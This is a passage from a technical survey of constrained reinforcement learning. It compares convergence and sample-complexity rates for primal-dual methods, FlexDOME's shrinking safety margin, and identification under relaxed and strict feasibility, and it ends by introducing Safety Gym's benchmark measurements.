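Regularisation reduced the late swings by a factor of about 80 with fresh data and 26 with reused data. Small swings do not show that a learner settled on the right policy, since a policy that stayed well over the limit would also have small swings. The reused-data runs lasted only 15,000 episodes, far fewer than the theorem requires.

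### From dual descent to primal-dual

Lu and colleagues return to the setting where the model is known and ask how accurately the learner has to solve the planning problem for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. The two extremes are dual descent, which solves it almost exactly before changing the multiplier, as the regularised alternating learner did, and a primal-dual method, which takes a single policy step per multiplier update.

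Dual descent can return a single policy because entropy makes the best response unique, even at the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The learner can therefore find the multiplier first and then solve one last planning problem to obtain the policy. But the policy is very sensitive to the multiplier. With τ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the multiplier can change p from 0.50 to 0.73. A smaller τ therefore requires a more accurate multiplier as well as smaller steps when updating it.

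With entropy alone, dual descent takes about ε^(−4) gradient evaluations. Adding the quadratic penalty reduces this to ε^(−2), because old errors in the dual variable then decay at a steady rate instead of accumulating. Lu and colleagues achieve this with only ordinary gradient steps, whereas an earlier method with the same rate used a more complicated acceleration scheme. They also drop the assumption, common in earlier work, that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

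With one policy step per price update, the policy lags behind its moving target. If the price moves slowly enough, the policy can keep up, and about ε^(−5) evaluations suffice. The learner does better if it first solves the planning problem accurately at the initial price, which takes only about log(1/ε) evaluations. Near the solution, each policy step roughly squares the remaining error, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001, apart from constants. With n policy steps per price update, the total is of order

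ε^(−(2 + 3/2ⁿ)).

This gives ε^(−3.5) for n = 1 and ε^(−2.75) for n = 2, and approaches the ε^(−2) of dual descent as n grows. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 10 million evaluations for n = 1, 316,000 for n = 2 and 10,000 for dual descent. The first few extra steps therefore provide most of the benefit of an accurate inner solution.

One of their demonstrations uses the two-action case with the limit moved from 0.5 to 0.3. Over about 1,000 updates, the plain primal-dual method oscillates and the new one, with n = 1, converges. This confirms the effect of regularisation but cannot test the tracking argument, because with only one state all actions share the same future, and a single policy step of the size they use solves the planning problem exactly. Their comparison on larger problems is a better test. One of these problems is a grid world with 21 states and 4 actions, where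 the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. For this comparison, they tuned each method by grid search and kept only settings whose final policy exceeded the limit by at most 0.001. Their method converged fastest, ahead of those of Ding and colleagues and Müller and colleagues, and did not oscillate.

The following rates are for a final policy within ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Rates measured in gradient evaluations in a known model are not comparable to rates measured in episodes in an unknown one.

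| Method | What it counts | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | gradient evaluations | ε^(−6) |
| Müller and colleagues, exact values | gradient evaluations | ε^(−10) |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step, accurate start | gradient evaluations | ε^(−3.5) |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | gradient evaluations | ε^(−2) |
| Müller and colleagues, learned model | episodes | ε^(−14) |
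| Kitamura, Kozuno and others | episodes | ε^(−7) |
| Tran and colleagues, fresh data for every update | episodes | ε^(−10) |
| Tran and colleagues, reused data | episodes | ε^(−6) |

A learner can calculate a policy's values if it knows the model. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from episodes and explore well enough for the estimates to be reliable. The lower bound on the number of episodes is of order ε^(−2), and mixtures of policies already achieve this exponent.

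## FlexDOME: near-constant violation at the price of higher regret

Regularisation stops a primal-dual learner from oscillating, but its bias can keep the learner slightly over the limit, so the strong violation keeps growing. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Its strong violation is constant up to logarithmic factors, and its strong regret is of order K^(5/6).

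The paper presents FlexDOME as the answer to a "fundamental trilemma" among stringent safety, strong regret that grows more slowly than K, and convergence of the last policy. Earlier methods achieved at most two of the three. The regularised methods have a good last policy, but their strong violation grows like K^0.93 or K^(6/7). CPD-PO (Stradi and colleagues) and OMDPD (Zhu and colleagues) reduce the violation to order √K but have no guarantee for the last policy. Zuo and colleagues also cite an algorithm with near-constant strong violation, but its regret bound is weak and its convergence guarantee covers only averages.

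The trilemma describes published algorithms; no theorem shows that the three aims conflict, and FlexDOME is meant to achieve all of them. However, a proven lower bound limits how well the first two can be achieved together. In the example that Zhou and colleagues adapted, every learner has strong regret or strong violation of at least order √K, so a learner with constant strong violation has strong regret of at least that order. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 after a million episodes, whereas K^(5/6) is 100,000.

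### A margin inside the price update

In episode k, FlexDOME replaces the limit b with b − Δ_k, where Δ_k is the margin. Its regularised Lagrangian is

L_k(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − b + Δ_k) + τ_k · Ent(π) + (τ_k/2) · λ².

The policy update is the one from the previous section, and the price update becomes

λ_{k+1} = (1 − η_k τ_k) λ_k + η_k (Ṽ_c(π_k) − b + Δ_k), clipped to the range from 0 to 4H/ζ.

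Each update of the Lagrange multiplier adds the margin, so the multiplier can rise even when the estimated cost is below b. The step size η_k and the regularisation strength τ_k also shrink over time. Reward and cost estimates are optimistic, so only the margin makes the learner cautious, as in OptPess-PrimalDual. The learner does not need a safe policy to start from, but it must know the Slater gap ζ, or a lower bound on it, to set the multiplier's range and the size of the margin.

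In the two-action case with known costs and a fixed τ of 0.1, a margin of 0.1 exactly cancels the overrun of 0.096. A margin of 0.2 moves p to 0.404, so the learner loses 0.096 in reward instead.

FlexDOME also works when the learner does not know the limit and only sees noisy readings of it. Zuo and He (2025) introduced this setting in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, giving as examples a self-driving car in unfamiliar territory and the safe dose of a new drug. Their algorithm, SPOT, bounds only the weak sums of regret and violation, both at order √K. It estimates the limit from a window of recent episodes that grows over time, whereas FlexDOME averages every reading so far. With five steps per episode, this average is within about 0.03 of the true limit after 10,000 episodes, with 90% confidence. The error shrinks like 1/√k, which is fast enough to leave the exponents in FlexDOME's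 bounds unchanged.

### The trade-off in a single episode

The analysis rests on a pair of inequalities that hold in every episode once the margin has fallen to ζ/2:

[V* − V_r(π_k)]₊ ≤ H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + τ_k H log A + (H/ζ) Δ_k,

[V_c(π_k) − b]₊ ≤ [ H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + (4H/ζ) τ_k − Δ_k ]₊.

The first term is the same in both. Φ_k is the potential from the previous section, now measured from the saddle point of the tightened problem. A policy still far from that point can err on reward, cost or both.

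The second terms are the biases from regularisation, familiar from the previous section, with the cap 4H/ζ standing in for the multiplier.

The margin adds the term HΔ_k/ζ to the reward bound, the usual limit on how much reward is lost by tightening the constraint. In the violation bound, the margin is subtracted from the sum of the other two errors, so if it is larger than that sum, the violation in that episode is exactly zero. In the two-action case H/ζ is 2, but each unit of margin reduces the reward by only one unit.

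### Why the margin must cover every late episode

Let e_k be the amount by which π_k exceeds the tightened limit. Its violation of the true limit is then e_k − Δ_k, so

weak violation = Σ_k (e_k − Δ_k),

strong violation = Σ_k [e_k − Δ_k]₊.

To control the weak sum, the margins only need to add up to as much as the errors, which is how OptPess-PrimalDual keeps its weak violation constant. Suppose that e_k alternates between 0.2 and 0, and the margin is always 0.1. The weak violation is then zero, but every second episode exceeds the limit by 0.1, so the strong violation is 5,000 after 100,000 episodes. To remove the strong violation, the margin has to be 0.2, which is the largest error.

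Without regularisation, the primal-dual learner in the two-action case swings between about 0.10 and 0.90 indefinitely, so its margin would have to stay near 0.4 and its regret would grow in proportion to K. Regularisation makes the swings die away, so the margin can shrink too.

Zuo and colleagues use the fact that if the ratio of error to margin tends to a number below 1, the error can exceed the margin in only finitely many episodes. After the last of these, no policy violates the constraint, so the strong violation stops growing.

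### Where K^(5/6) comes from

The theorem uses η_k = k^(−5/6) and τ_k = k^(−1/6). We can explain these exponents by writing η_k = k^(−u) and τ_k = k^(−v) and tracking the four sources of error.

| Source of error | How it depends on the settings | Order at u = 5/6, v = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the starting policy from the target | dies out only if u + v ≤ 1 | k^(−1/2) |
| Steps of finite size | √(η_k/τ_k) | k^(−1/3) |
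| Estimation from data | √(η_k · √k) | k^(−1/6) |
| Bias from regularisation | τ_k | k^(−1/6) |

The estimation term arises because the errors of the first k episodes add up to order √k, and each enters the potential with a weight of at most about η_k. The outer square root comes from the √Φ_k in the inequalities.

A larger u reduces the estimation error and a larger v reduces the bias, but u + v cannot exceed 1, because the steps would then shrink too fast for the effect of the starting point to disappear completely. With u = 1 − v, the estimation error is of order k^(−(1/2 − v)/2) and the bias is of order k^(−v). They shrink at the same rate when v = 1/6.

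The margin has to cover both, so it can't shrink faster than k^(−1/6). It also includes a logarithmic factor and a constant large enough for the margin to exceed the bound on the estimation error. The first two errors in the table shrink faster, so any margin of order k^(−1/6) eventually exceeds them. Since the sum of k^(−1/6) over K episodes is about (6/5)·K^(5/6), the margins and the regularisation bias each contribute strong regret of order K^(5/6).

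The average loss per episode falls like K^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. In the two-action case with known costs and a margin of 2τ_k (far smaller than the theorem's), p is about 0.40 after a million episodes and 0.47 after a billion, provided the learner tracks the moving saddle point.

The written proof has a gap here because no term accounts for the saddle point moving as τ_k and Δ_k shrink. Each step compares the new policy with the old saddle point, but the next step starts from the distance to the new one. The movement could matter because the potential shrinks by only a fraction 1/k in each episode. In the two-action example, the target for p moves by about 2 × 10^(−8) per episode after a million episodes, while the step size is still 10^(−5), so the learner can easily follow. A general proof would need a bound on this movement.

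### What the last-iterate theorem covers

A separate theorem covers the last policy when the target error ε is fixed in advance and the settings are constant, with η of order ε³ and both τ and the margin of order ε. After at least order ε^(−4)·log(1/ε) updates, the policy achieves a reward within order ε of the optimum and does not exceed the limit.

The proof assumes that the learner knows the model, so the theorem counts updates rather than episodes. The method of Lu and colleagues needs only about ε^(−3.5) gradient evaluations in a known discounted model, but its final policy may exceed the limit by ε. Any method with such a guarantee can easily remove this violation by enforcing a slightly stricter limit. FlexDOME does this with a margin larger than its other errors combined.

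When the model is unknown, the per-episode inequalities imply more than this theorem states. With the shrinking settings, the policy in every sufficiently late episode k respects the limit and is suboptimal by order k^(−1/6), up to logarithms, so reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−6) episodes. Tran and colleagues give the same rate for FlexDOME and for their own method with reused data. Their guarantee covers only the final policy of a run tuned to one ε, and that policy may exceed the limit by order ε.

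### Experiments where cost equals reward

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated CMDPs with 20 states, five actions, a horizon of five steps and one constraint. Each run lasted 80,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over five seeds. The baselines were the plain primal-dual method of Efroni and colleagues and the regularised method of Kitamura, Kozuno and others.

Each action has a reward of 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin flip when the problem is created, and a utility of one minus its reward. The policy must achieve at least half of the highest attainable utility. When this constraint is rewritten in terms of costs, each action's cost equals its reward. The best permitted policy therefore earns exactly b, while a policy that earns less incurs only regret and one that earns more incurs only violation. The test is a many-state version of the two-action case.

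When the learners received only noisy readings of the limit, only FlexDOME kept its violation near zero in each episode, and its strong violation levelled off. Both baselines oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME was again the safest but had slightly higher regret than the method of Kitamura, Kozuno and others.

The ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, support the explanation above. Without regularisation, the severe oscillations came back. A version given the true limit did about as well as the one that estimated it. In a separate test, a larger margin reduced the violation and increased the regret.

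These problems are a mild test of the trade-off, because each unit of margin reduces reward by exactly one unit. Where safety requires giving up more reward, the inequalities allow a loss of up to H/ζ per unit of margin. The comparison also leaves out OptCMDP, CPD-PO and DOPE, all of which have regret bounds of order √K.

### How large the constant is

In the experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the exploration bonuses by 10^(−3) and the margin by 10^(−5), the latter because the theoretical margin is too conservative. The theorem's margin is

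Δ_k = (18/5) · √(H³C_B) · k^(−1/6) · log(4SAHk/δ)^(1/4),

where C_B collects the constants of the estimation error. In the test problems, nearly every state offers an action with zero cost, so ζ is about 2.5. That makes C_B about 136,000, of which the unknown limit accounts for only 25. With δ = 0.1, the margin is then about 26,000 in the first episode and still 4,900 in the last, although no policy can cost more than 5. Scaled down, it falls from 0.26 to 0.05. The runs therefore show that a small shrinking margin works on these problems, but the theorem does not cover a margin of that size.

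The proof of constant violation treats the period before the margin reaches ζ/2 separately and allows a violation of up to H in each of its episodes. The length of this period is of order

H^18 · S³ · A^(3/2) / ζ^9,

up to logarithms, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by about 260,000 if ζ stays the same. For the test problems it comes to about 2 × 10^27 episodes, and even for the two-action case it is about 2 × 10^17. OptCMDP's strong violation bound of order √K is the smaller of the two for the first 6 × 10^49 episodes or so on the test problems, ignoring its constants and logarithms.

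Another constant, exp(H(1 + 4H/ζ + log A)), delays the guarantee further. It is a factor in the bound on the error from finite steps and is about 10^23 for the test problems. The margin eventually exceeds this error, but in the written proof this happens long after the initial period.

A real run with the theorem's margin would probably violate the limit much less than the bound allows. While the margin is larger than any policy can satisfy, the Lagrange multiplier rises to its cap and the learner chooses low-cost actions almost regardless of reward. In the two-action case, it would play B nearly all the time and lose 1/2 per episode, so the initial period would mostly add regret rather than violation.

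### Whether safety has to cost this much

Zuo and colleagues call their exponents the optimal balance within their regularised primal-dual framework. The calculation above is consistent with this, but it balances upper bounds for one kind of algorithm, so it does not show that constant strong violation requires regret of order K^(5/6).

Combining two methods described earlier gives a better rate. A learner without a safe policy can first ignore the reward and minimise cost until it has proved that some policy's cost is strictly below the limit, then run DOPE from that policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses the same two-stage approach. All violation occurs in the first stage, whose length does not depend on K, and DOPE's regret is of order √K. Because no policy in the second stage violates the limit, this is also a bound on its strong regret. On the test problems, the first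 stage would take about 8,000 episodes at the standard rate for unconstrained identification, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the strong violation would be at most about 40,000.

This combination has no guarantee for its last policy. A user who needs a single policy can draw one at random from the second stage. The drawn policy is safe and, with good probability, close to optimal.

FlexDOME's remaining advantage is that it needs less computation. It evaluates one policy and makes one update per episode, whereas DOPE solves a linear programme with about S²AH unknowns, or 10,000 for the test problems. Zuo and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop.

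## How many episodes identification takes, with and without permitted violations

FlexDOME takes on the order of ε^(−6) episodes to bring its policies within ε of the optimum. A learner that may return a mixture needs only order ε^(−2). For such a learner, Liu and colleagues prove that order SAH³/ε² episodes are enough under relaxed feasibility, where the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the limit, order SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes are enough, where ζ is the Slater gap. Both rates match lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

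The relaxed rate is the same as the best rate without any constraint. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, it comes to 4 million episodes, compared with 400 million for OptCMDP.

### Planning with prices inside an estimated model

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues works as follows:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities for each state, action and step, and revises an estimate only when the number of visits has doubled. The new estimate uses only the visits since the last revision. After the 64th visit, for example, it uses visits 33 to 64, and it stays fixed until the 128th.
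2. It adds a bonus to each reward and subtracts a similar one from each cost. For an estimate based on n visits, the bonus is of order √(vL/n) + HL/n, where v is the estimated variance of the value at the next step and L is a logarithmic factor.
3. It shifts the limit from b to b + ε/2 under relaxed feasibility, or to b − ζε/(2H) under strict feasibility.
4. It solves the resulting constrained problem approximately, in T rounds. Each round finds the best policy at the current price by backward induction, changes the price according to the constraint error, and rounds it to the nearest point on a fine grid.
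5. It plays the mixture of these T policies for one episode.

The Lagrange multiplier can oscillate during the T rounds, as it does in OptDual-CMDP, but here the oscillations stay inside the computation. In each episode the learner plays only the average policy, which nearly solves the estimated problem.

Loosening the limit in step 3 also removes ζ from the relaxed rate. The looser limit guarantees that the estimated problem has a Slater gap of at least about ε/2, so Lagrange multipliers up to order H/ε are large enough even if the true gap ζ is tiny.

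The computation is heavy. Under relaxed feasibility, the learner solves T planning problems for each model, where T is of order H⁴/ε⁴, or 100 million for the sizes above. It can reuse a solution until the model changes, which happens only when the visit count for one of the 400 combinations of state, action and step doubles. Each count can double at most 22 times in 4 million episodes, so there are up to 8,800 models and nearly 10^12 planning problems, ignoring constants.

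### Why the unconstrained proofs fail

OptCMDP's bound is 100 times larger for these sizes. It is larger by a factor of H because it allows the largest possible variance of the next-step value at every step, which gives H³, although these variances add up to at most H² over an episode. The other factor, the number N of possible next states, comes from a statistical difficulty that the doubling and the price grid address.

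Suppose the learner has tried an action n times and uses the results to estimate the average value of the next state. If it fixed the values before collecting the data, the estimate is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and H, so its error is about H/√n, however many possible next states there are. In practice the learner computes the values from the same data, and they may be high for the states whose probabilities the data overestimate. Requiring the estimated probabilities of all N possible next states to be accurate at once allows for this, but increases the error bound to about H·√(N/n).

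Unconstrained theory has two ways to avoid the factor N, and Liu and colleagues explain why neither carries over directly. Suppose, for example, that the first step leads to state L or state R with equal probability. In each state, a costly action has cost 1 and gives a reward of 1 in L or 0.6 in R, while the alternative has zero cost and zero reward. With a limit of 1/2 on expected cost, the best policy takes the costly action only in L.

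Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) compare the estimated values with the optimal policy's values, which do not depend on the data. Their argument requires the optimal policy to be at least as good as the learner's policy in every state, but here the optimal policy is best only for the episode as a whole. In the example, it earns nothing in R, while a policy that takes the costly action only in R earns 0.6 there.

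*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* uses the order of backward induction instead. The values at step 2 depend only on data from step 2 onwards, so they are independent of the transition estimates at step 1 once the visit counts are fixed. The proof then covers every possible pattern of visit counts, and the number of patterns stays manageable because the learner revises only when a count doubles. A cost limit breaks this independence, because whether the learner can take the costly action in R within the limit depends on its estimates of the probabilities of L and R, which come from step 1.

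Fixing the Lagrange multiplier restores the independence. With a multiplier of 0.8, the costly action is worth taking in L but not in R, whatever the chances of reaching them. The multiplier the learner uses still depends on all the data, but if it is restricted to a finite grid, a bound that holds for every value on the grid also holds for the one used. For the sizes above, the grid has about 100 million points, which adds only about 18 to the logarithm in the bound.

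### What happens while it learns

The algorithm does not need a known safe policy. Liu and colleagues mention this assumption when they discuss related work, but its inputs include ζ but not a safe policy, and the relaxed settings do not depend even on ζ. The learner can therefore exceed the limit while it learns, even under strict feasibility, which applies only to the returned policy.

Under relaxed feasibility, the bounds on regret and weak violation are both of order √(SAH³K) when K is the number of episodes that corresponds to the chosen ε. For 4 million episodes, this expression equals 400,000, or 0.1 per episode. If the learner ran for more episodes with the same settings, the violation bound would grow in proportion to K, because the limit would stay loosened by ε/2.

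Under strict feasibility, the safety margin accounts for most of the regret bound. With ζ = 1 and 400 million episodes, the margin contributes about 20 million and estimation errors about 4 million. In return, once K is a large enough multiple of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), the margins add up to more than the estimation errors, so the weak violation is zero or less. Early episodes can still exceed the limit because their estimation errors are much larger than the margin of 0.005.

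The theorems bound only weak sums, but the algorithm's structure suggests that the strong sums are also small. Each episode's policy nearly meets the shifted limit in the estimated model, so its overrun comes from that episode's own errors, as in OptCMDP.

The algorithm returns the mixture of all the policies it has played, and each of those policies is a mixture of T deterministic policies. As with OptDual-CMDP, the guarantee does not cover a single deterministic policy drawn from the collection.

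### Why a narrow margin is expensive

Any method for relaxed feasibility can be made strict if ζ is known. Set

Δ = ζε/(2H),

and run the method with limit b − Δ and target error Δ. The returned policy costs at most b. Tightening the limit loses at most HΔ/ζ = ε/2 in reward, and the method's own error adds at most Δ, which is no more than ε/2. The method now has to be accurate to Δ instead of ε, and because the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the error, it increases by a factor of 4H²/ζ². The algorithm of Liu and colleagues has the same dependence on H/ζ.

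The following table uses the same sizes as before and omits constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Slater gap ζ | Cost accuracy, about | Factor H²/ζ² | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | any | 0.1 | – | 4 million |
| Strict | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 400 million |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 40 billion |

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) use a two-armed example to explain the extra factor. Arm 1 has reward H and cost b + ζ, and arm 2 has reward 0 and cost b − ζ. The best policy plays each arm half the time and earns H/2.

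Suppose H = 10, ζ = 0.1, and the learner overestimates the cost of arm 2 by 0.01. It then calculates that it must play arm 2 with probability 0.526 to stay within the limit, which lowers its reward by 0.26. With ζ = 1, the same error lowers its reward by only 0.025. The loss is larger when ζ is small because the arms' costs are closer together, so the learner has to shift more probability between them to correct the same apparent excess.

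If the learner instead underestimates the cost of arm 2 by 0.01, it plays arm 2 too rarely and exceeds the limit by about 0.005. Relaxed feasibility permits this violation, so the learner can favour reward when it is uncertain about cost, and an error in its cost estimate never causes a much larger loss of reward.

The factor H²/ζ² describes the difficulty of problems in which the safest policy earns almost no reward and the best one earns close to H. Other problems with a small Slater gap can be easier, because each unit of margin can reduce the reward by much less than the upper bound of H/ζ.

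### Where the lower bounds come from

The lower bound for relaxed feasibility comes from unconstrained problems. Domingues, Ménard, Kaufmann and Valko proved in 2021 that some of these take at least order SAH³/ε² episodes. An unconstrained problem can be written as a CMDP with a limit that no policy can exceed, such as b = H, so the same bound applies to any learner that handles every CMDP.

For strict feasibility, Liu and colleagues use a lower bound by Vaswani and colleagues. It concerns infinite-horizon problems with discount factor γ, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. The learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. Vaswani and colleagues prove that some problems require order

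SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

queries. In their construction, a sequence of predictable moves leads to each of the important states. The learner has to find out whether one of SA state-action pairs has a slightly different probability of staying where it is. The difference changes the cost by only about ε(1 − γ)ζ, but a learner that misses it either breaks the limit or loses more than ε in reward.

This bound also applies to a learner without a simulator. A learner with a simulator can run any online algorithm by querying the simulator one step after another, so an online algorithm that beat the bound would also beat it with a simulator.

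Replacing 1/(1 − γ) by H gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) queries. Each episode uses H queries, so this is equivalent to SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes. The remaining factor of H has to come from transition probabilities that differ from step to step, which give the learner H times as many probabilities to estimate. The unconstrained bounds for episodes gain a factor of H in the same way.

Liu and colleagues conclude that learning online is as easy as learning with a simulator. This holds for the hardest problems of a given size, where the important states are easy to reach, but it need not hold for a particular problem. In the two-route example, a learner with a simulator could sample the actions in s2 directly, without taking the poor first action or waiting for a chance visit.

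### Learners that can query any state

Vaswani and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches their lower bound and returns a mixture of policies. It queries every state-action pair equally often and uses the results to estimate a model. It then alternates between computing the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and updating the multiplier, which it rounds. Liu and colleagues' algorithm later did the same. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm needs order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) queries under relaxed feasibility and order SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility.

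Vaswani and colleagues instead handle the dependence between values and data by adding a small random amount to every reward. This makes the best action in each state better than the others by a measurable gap. The best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier then stays the same when the data for one state-action pair change slightly, so the proof can treat the policy as almost independent of those data. In the relaxed case, the random amounts change the value of any policy by at most ε/8.

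Their proof depends on this way of solving the estimated problem. If the learner uses an arbitrary solver, such as a standard linear programming solver, their best bound has S² in place of S. They leave open whether such solvers really need more episodes or whether this is only a limit of the proof.

The algorithm takes ζ as an input, but the learner can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra queries. With 10 states, 4 actions, 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the estimate takes about 4 million queries, compared with 40 billion for strict identification at ε = 0.1.

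*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends both settings to multiple constraints. The Slater gap is then the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all the constraints at once. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the same two settings for linear CMDPs.

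*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies a single run that never ends, where reward and cost are long-run averages per step. Two quantities replace the horizon. The bias span, written W here, limits how much the starting state can affect a policy's accumulated reward or cost relative to its long-run average. The transient time B limits how long any policy takes, on average, to reach the states it then keeps revisiting.

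| Setting | Unit | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, no simulator (Liu and colleagues) | episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Discounted, simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | queries | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Average reward, simulator (Wei and colleagues) | queries | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) |

In the last row, strict feasibility multiplies the number of queries by 1/ζ². This is the same factor as H²/ζ² in different units, because costs and ζ in this row are averages per step and cannot exceed 1.

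Wei and colleagues solve a discounted problem with γ so close to 1 that discounting hardly matters. Under relaxed feasibility, for example, 1/(1 − γ) is 3,200 when B + W = 20 and ε = 0.1. Using their choice of γ in Vaswani and colleagues' relaxed-feasibility bound, and rescaling the error, would give order SA(B + W)/ε³ queries. To replace ε³ with ε², Wei and colleagues assume that the random variation in every policy's discounted value stays below a bound that depends on B + W.

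The lower bounds leave part of the strict rate open, because the term with W holds for every learner but the term with B holds only for learners that query all state-action pairs equally often. A learner that adapted its queries to earlier results might do better on problems with long transient times.

The mixture is also harder to justify here than in the episodic setting. The user draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever, so the limit holds only on average over runs.

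### Faster rates on a fixed problem

The lower bounds of order 1/ε² rely on problems that get harder as ε shrinks, because the differences the learner has to detect shrink too. On a fixed problem, the distance between the corners of the linear programme does not depend on ε. The 1/ε rate of Jiang and Ye relies on this separation, because their self-correcting budgets work only once the learner has identified which corner to aim for.

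To find this corner, the learner solves the linear programme with estimated rewards, costs and transitions, and then runs two kinds of test:

- It forces one entry of the occupancy measure to zero and solves the programme again. If the optimal value changes by less than the estimation error allows, it leaves that entry at zero. Otherwise it restores the entry.
- It removes one cost limit and solves again. If the value hardly changes, that limit is redundant.

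The entries and limits that remain form what linear programming calls a basis. They give as many equations as unknowns, so they determine the policy. In the two-action case, forcing the entry for A to zero lowers the value from 1/2 to 0, and forcing the entry for B to zero leaves no permitted policy. Removing the limit raises the value from 1/2 to 1. The learner therefore keeps both actions and the limit, and solves two equations for two probabilities. (PRI's pruning phase tests actions in a similar way, but compares runs of Triple-Q instead of linear programmes.)

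The learner repeats these tests whenever the number of samples per pair reaches a power of two. Several corners may be optimal, but because the tests run in a fixed order, the learner eventually picks the same one every time.

For N cost limits in the discounted setting, the number of queries is of order

(S + N)³SA / (α²ξσ(1 − γ) · min{σ², (1 − γ)²G}) · log²(1/ε)/ε.

Here α is the smallest cost limit, and ξ is the smallest positive entry of the optimal occupancy measure. G is the square of the smallest non-zero change the tests must detect. σ is the smallest absolute eigenvalue of the system of equations, and it is close to zero when small errors in the coefficients can change the solution a lot.

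Jiang and Ye assume that every state has an action with no cost, which ensures a positive Slater gap. Their learner returns a single policy, computed from the average occupancy measure, rather than a mixture. The policy may exceed each limit by ε. The guarantee applies to the policy's reward and cost averaged over all the data the learner might have collected, so it is not a PAC guarantee.

The faster rate improves on the worst-case rate only for very small errors. Without cost limits, the bound becomes S⁴A/((1 − γ)⁴ξGε), apart from logarithms. With 10 states, 1/(1 − γ) = 10, G = 1/4 and ξ = 0.1, the largest value possible with ten states, this bound is below the worst-case rate only when ε is less than about 0.0000025. The threshold is this small partly because of the analysis, which Jiang and Ye acknowledge has a poor dependence on S and 1 − γ.

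They also cover a learner without a simulator, which explores by following one fixed policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair. The bound then increases by a factor of 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited pair. If the policy reaches some state only once in a million steps, the bound is at least a million times larger.

### Exploring before the reward is known

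Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ignore regret altogether. Their learner first explores without using rewards or costs, until it knows the transitions well enough to plan for any weighted combination of them. Only then does it deal with the constraints:

1. It picks weights for the reward and the costs, and computes a nearly optimal policy for that combination from the exploration data.
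2. It runs the policy for one episode to measure its total reward and costs.
3. It adjusts the weights to emphasise whichever requirements the policies have missed so far, and repeats.
4. It returns an equal mixture of the policies it has computed.

This procedure finds a policy whose totals come as close as possible to a target set, for example "reward at least 5 and cost at most 2". The learner finds the highest attainable reward by binary search over reward targets. The target set can be any convex set, so the method also covers constraints other than simple upper limits.

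Under relaxed feasibility with d constraints, the total is on the order of min{d, S}·SAH⁴/ε² episodes. With one constraint and the usual sizes, that is about 40 million episodes, ten times Liu and colleagues' figure. Almost all of these episodes are in the exploration phase, since measuring the policies takes only about H²/ε², or 10,000.

Ignoring regret does not improve the worst-case rate for identification, because the learner of Liu and colleagues keeps its regret at order √K and still needs the fewest episodes possible in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Optimistic learners do the same in problems without constraints.

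Exploring first lets the user change the objective afterwards. Someone who has not decided between a cost limit of 2 and a limit of 3 can compute a policy for each from the same exploration data. Switching later to strict feasibility takes more episodes, because the exploration must then be accurate to about ζε/(2H) instead of ε. During exploration, the only bound on the regret and the violation is the maximum of H per episode, so the method suits a simulator or a test site where violations do no harm.

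## What benchmarks for deep safe reinforcement learning measure

The episode counts so far have been proved only for tables of states or linear features. They do not apply to the neural networks used in deep reinforcement learning, which can control a robot or read camera images. Researchers therefore compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks. Nearly all comparisons report the reward and cost of the final policy. Some also report the cost incurred during training, but almost none report regret.

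### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was built to measure how well learners respect safety constraints while they train. In its 18 constrained tasks, one of three robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used episodes of 1,000 steps, charged a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, and set a limit of 25 on the expected cost per episode. They recommend three measurements:

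- the average return (total reward per episode) of the final policy;
- the average cost per episode of the final policy;
- the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps.

The first two resemble best-policy identification, with the last iterate as the policy the algorithm outputs. But nobody knows the optimal reward V* for these tasks, so the return doesn't measure how far a policy is from optimal. Ray and colleagues instead compare the return with that of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard deep learning algorithm that ignores the costs.

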